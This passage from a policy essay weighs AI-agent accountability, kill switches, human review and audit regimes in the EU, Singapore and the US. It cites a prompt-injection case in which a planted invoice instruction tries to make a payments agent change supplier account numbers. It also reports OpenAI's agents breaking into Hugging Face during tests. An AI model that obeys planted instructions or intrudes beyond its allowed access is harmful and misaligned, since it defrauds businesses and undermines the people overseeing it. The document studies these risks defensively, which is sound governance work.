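These divisions are much easier to make beforehand. IMDA warns that accountability can diffuse across the many parties that build and run an agent, and advises organisations to define each party's responsibilities, including those of outside vendors. Popovski, in *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, an article for the Governance Institute of Australia, wants boards to approve a statement of authority for each agent, setting out what it may decide and when it must hand over to a person. He also argues that companies that deploy agents shouldn't pass accountability up to the developer. He is right about the companies' own choices, but they can't inspect the model, so the developer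 should still answer for what only it could have known.

If the wholesaler replaces the clerk's approvals with a classifier, nobody sees each payment before it goes out, so nobody can fairly be blamed for missing a bad one. Whoever chose the classifier can still be held accountable for that choice. Tests give the company a rough error rate in advance, which most companies don't have for their clerks, so that person knew some bad payments would get through. They should be able to explain why the rate was acceptable, what limits the loss when the classifier fails, and who would notice the failure. The vendor should answer for the accuracy of the rate it advertised and for warning customers if the rate gets worse.

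It would be fairer to have the clerk properly check 20 of the week's payments, chosen at random, and answer for those than to have her sign a weekly list of everything the classifier passed. The company may want the signed list because it keeps a human name on the record, but at 300 payments a day, she would be signing for 1,500 payments she had never examined.

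## Whether the requirements bind in practice

A clerk who signs a weekly list of 1,500 payments without examining them would satisfy a rule that a named person must sign off on every payment, but the signature wouldn't stop a bad one. Other safeguards for AI agents can also produce complete records without changing how the agent behaves.

The framework from Singapore's IMDA distinguishes two ways to keep an agent from using a tool, which helps show whether a rule binds in practice. A company can write an instruction in the agent's prompt, the text that describes its job, or set the tool to block the agent. IMDA prefers blocking, especially for riskier actions, because it follows fixed logic and applies to everyone in the same way, while instructions tend to differ from one user to the next.

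Suppose the wholesaler writes "never change a supplier's account number" in its agent's prompt. The agent will probably obey nearly all the time. But it also reads invoices, and a fraudster can put a contrary instruction in one. If the database gives the agent read-only access to account numbers, the agent cannot change them even if it follows the fraudster's instruction.

One of IMDA's case studies takes this further. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits, blocks anything outside them and records the attempt in a tamper-proof log. The agent never sees anyone's bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

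IMDA accepts that fixed rules don't suit every risk. Harmful content, for example, takes too many forms for a simple rule to catch, and an AI model may detect it better. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises companies to add monitoring or human review.

### Five questions to ask of a requirement

A requirement is *structural* if a mechanism fulfils it without relying on anyone's continued good intentions, and if others can check that mechanism. It is *aspirational* if it names a desired result, such as vigilance, without a mechanism, test or consequence that secures it. Five questions help to tell them apart:

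- Does it work if nobody is paying attention?
- Does something outside the agent's instructions enforce it?
- Does someone test it on a schedule, with a pass mark?
- Can an outsider, such as a regulator or an auditor, verify it?
- Does failure have a consequence?

Terminal 3's hardware does well on the first two. The other three matter because mechanisms weaken over time. An engineer at the wholesaler might give the agent write access to account numbers for an afternoon to fix a backlog, then forget to remove it. Without a test or an outside check, the company would still believe the agent can't change account numbers.

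| Requirement | Works without attention? | Enforced outside the agent's instructions? | Tested, with a pass mark? | Verifiable by an outsider? | Consequence for failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to be aware of automation bias | No | No | No | Only the paperwork | Hard to apply |
| EU stop button | No | Probably | Partly | Partly | Yes, from December 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if it passed | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
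| EU kill functionality for trading | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore's checkpoints | Partly | Yes, if built as advised | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI's pause procedure | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not yet | No |

Several of these marks are debatable. A vendor might meet the EU's duty on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual. A regulator could confirm that the paragraph exists but would struggle to prove that a customer's clerk had stopped being aware of the bias, so a fine would be difficult to justify.

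The EU's stop-button requirement is easier to enforce because someone can press the button and see what happens. It is still only probably enforceable, because Article 14 also allows "a similar procedure", and a vendor might argue that typing "stop" to the agent qualifies. The Act's general rules require providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, against measures chosen in advance, but Article 14 doesn't set a time limit for the stop or require drills after the sale. Most providers of systems on the Act's main high-risk list are also allowed to assess their own compliance.

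The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer to be able to stop inference, which it can do at its own servers regardless of the model's behavior. But the bill does not require regular drills, and its shutdown standards are voluntary. The Secretary of Homeland Security might try to require a test through the rules on what it means to "maintain" a switch, though the bill does not require one.

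The bill's mark for outside verification could be a little higher. The Secretary could investigate and subpoena documents at any time, in addition to conducting the audit that follows an order. That might reveal before an emergency that a company's switch had never worked. The public would still learn little, because under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit.

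The bill's large fines would bind companies only partly, because the 30-day grace period for technical defects starts when a company discovers the defect. If a company never tests its kill switch, it may never discover a defect, and the period would never start. However, the Secretary would have to consider good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, which gives companies some reason to look for faults and report them.

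The trading rule is rated "mostly" for testing because it requires firms to be able to cancel orders "immediately" but sets no numerical time limit, and each firm judges its own results. A person also usually has to decide to use the kill functionality. But regulators can ask for a firm's yearly self-assessment and fine firms for weak controls.

Singapore's checkpoints are rated "partly" for attention because they block an action when the reviewer is absent, but not when she approves it without reading it. IMDA also recommends audits of human oversight, but sets no pass mark for them. The checkpoints and audits are only measures that organisations "should consider", so a company that ignores this advice breaks no rule.

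OpenAI's procedure relies on automatic monitors to raise the alarm and on people to pause the run. Its two half-hour targets would make good pass marks for a drill, but they have little force until someone measures performance against them. OpenAI can also change the procedure at any time.

Adding up the marks would be misleading. The trading rule scores best partly because cancelling orders is a narrow task with a clear result. A duty to stop everything an agent has started is harder to test but more useful to the wholesaler.

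### Whether anyone can enforce a state of mind

The EU's duty on automation bias binds least in practice because it concerns how the clerk thinks. The wholesaler can prove that she attended a course on automation bias, but not that the course made her less prone to it.

The company could instead measure what she does. It could require her to catch at least 80% of planted bad payments while rejecting no more than 5% of good ones. If she missed either target, the payment software would automatically stop the agent from paying any account added in the past month.

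This rule still works if the clerk stops reading, because her score falls and the agent loses a permission. Suppose she normally catches 90% of planted payments, the company plants two a day, and her score is based on the latest 50. If her catch rate suddenly drops to 14%, about what Anthropic's testers managed, her score will typically fall below 80% on the fourth working day. Real fraud could get through before then, so the company would still want an automatic hold on newly changed account numbers.

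Luck also affects the score. A clerk who would catch 85% of planted payments in the long run has about a 12% chance of scoring below 80% on any 50 of them. A clerk whose long-run rate is 70% has about an 8% chance of passing. It is tolerable to restrict the agent for a few weeks because of an unlucky score, but not to dismiss the clerk.

A catch rate doesn't show why a reviewer missed a bad payment. She might have trusted the agent too much, been tired, or had a screen that hid the relevant fact. This hardly matters when the duty falls on the company, which controls the workload and the screen and has to fix whichever is at fault. So a duty to show that reviewers catch errors can be structural, unlike the duty to be aware of automation bias. The EU's unfinished technical standards could include the catch rate as a measure.

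If reviewers at most companies performed like Anthropic's testers, nearly all of them would fail an 80% pass mark. A regulator under pressure might then lower the mark until companies passed, and so certify a safeguard that misses most dangerous actions. It would do better to keep the mark and make companies that fail rely on automatic limits.

In *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, David Hardoon (2026), a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, wants companies to hold AI agents and human workers to the same measurable standards. He compares AI voice agents in call centres with the people who handle the same calls. Companies demand full transcripts, continuous monitoring and kill switches for the AI, but judge the people mostly by occasional sampling and a supervisor's opinion. He would also monitor workers for fatigue, as some cars do with drivers.

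In May 2026 IMDA added override rates and response times to its advice, so Hardoon's claim a month earlier that nearly every framework treats the human as a trustworthy backstop was already becoming less true. His call to treat humans and agents equally also goes too far, because constant monitoring can make a person's job miserable, while a company can record everything an agent does without harming it. Planted requests test the part of the clerk's work that the safeguard depends on, without monitoring the rest of her day.

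### What a mandate adds

Even without a law, companies have some reason to prepare for emergencies, which cost them money. But others can suffer much of the damage. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI monitored its tests. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on being able to stop its agents, and a rival that spends even less can charge lower prices until something goes wrong.

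A mandate also makes people prepare for a shutdown in advance, when they can do it calmly. Knight Capital lacked a shutdown procedure, and OpenAI lacked a tool for halting tests across the whole company. Both are fairly easy to specify ahead of time. A rule requiring them would not have guaranteed a quick stop, but it would have given staff a procedure or tool to use.

Shutdown drills also help auditors. It is easier to find out whether a company held a drill in March and how long the stop took than to decide whether the company "effectively oversees" its agents.

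The best evidence that mandatory self-assessment helps comes from British trading firms. The FCA found their self-assessments better in 2025 than in 2018, but its review had no comparison group of firms without the duty, so other pressures may explain the improvement. The duty did at least produce documents in which the regulator could find gaps.

### Paper compliance, false confidence and neglected prevention

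Hardoon calls much of AI governance "performative", meaning that it looks impressive on paper but does little about how people and machines make decisions together. His essay is an opinion piece with no audit results, but regulators' investigations in other industries give his complaint some support.

Requirements can exist formally without binding in practice. For example, the FCA and FINRA found gaps in trading firms' self-assessments and yearly reviews, and Citigroup's trader dismissed a pop-up warning that was formally a checkpoint.

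Uber's test cars are the clearest example involving human oversight. The company banned operators from using phones and filmed them with a camera, so it could have shown an auditor both a policy and a monitoring system, but it rarely watched the videos.

In each of these cases, the company had a rule or a device but did not regularly check whether it did its job. Missing checks are therefore a place to look for paper compliance, though the cases don't show how common it is, because supervisors and accident investigators look hardest at faults. A mandate that requires only that a kill switch exist would repeat the mistake. A yearly drill with an outside observer would be harder to fake.

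An untested kill switch can be worse than none if a company trusts it enough to relax other limits. To use invented numbers, suppose the wholesaler has no switch and lets its agent pay out at most $50,000 a night. It then installs one, assumes the switch would prevent 95% of the losses on a bad night, and raises the limit to $500,000. It now expects to lose no more than $25,000. If the switch would in fact prevent only half of the losses, the company could lose $250,000, five times as much as it risked without a switch.

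The remaining objection is that a law about stopping agents draws attention away from preventing harm. Popovski argues that a kill switch should be the last resort, and that companies should ask whether an agent ought to have had the authority to act at all. He recommends least privilege, giving an agent only the access it needs. A company can limit the information an agent receives, the systems it can enter, and what it can send to outsiders.

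The wholesaler's figures support him. Even if the technician meets her ten-minute limit, the company loses five payments, or $45,000. If the agent had never been able to edit account numbers, this fraud would have failed without anyone having to be woken. But least privilege only protects against dangers that someone has thought of, and an agent that has to pay suppliers can still pay the wrong one, so a switch is useful for the failures that remain.

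Popovski includes a "mandatory fail-safe mechanism for high-risk AI systems" among the controls he wants, so he objects to relying on a kill switch alone. It is unclear whether mandating kill switches leads companies to do less prevention. A company with a fixed safety budget might well spend it on whatever the law requires. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring companies to show how much damage an agent could do before anyone stopped it, since a company can limit that damage by tightening the agent's permissions as well as by making the switch faster.

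### The White House accord and its auditors

In the United States, the next outside checks on AI developers will come from a voluntary agreement. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord sets out four layers of control:

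- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino's account of these layers includes neither a kill switch nor human review of agents' actions. The companies did agree to ensure that their models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. A company could reasonably conclude that it needs a quick way to stop a model that does so, but it could also decide that better monitoring is enough.

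The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

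The accord's main contribution on the five questions is outside verification. Failure has no legal consequence. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A broken public promise could still embarrass a company or worry its investors, but a company can avoid embarrassment by promising very little in its minimum standards.

The value of the audits will depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might assess controls it helped design, or agree to leave out the largest risks. Two developers could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but her objection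 is sound, and financial auditors have had such rules for decades.

She wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the developer, explain their methods and state what they left out. She also describes a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC, which combines an established type of security examination with technical tests of AI agents, including quarterly retests. Quarterly testing suits agents better than a yearly audit because agents change so often.

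The roadmaps due on 31 December should give the first sign of whether the audits will cover shutdown. If a company's roadmap includes a way to halt a model everywhere it runs within a set time, an auditor can test it with a drill. If it includes only monitoring, an auditor could honestly approve a system that detects agents like those in July and leaves them running.
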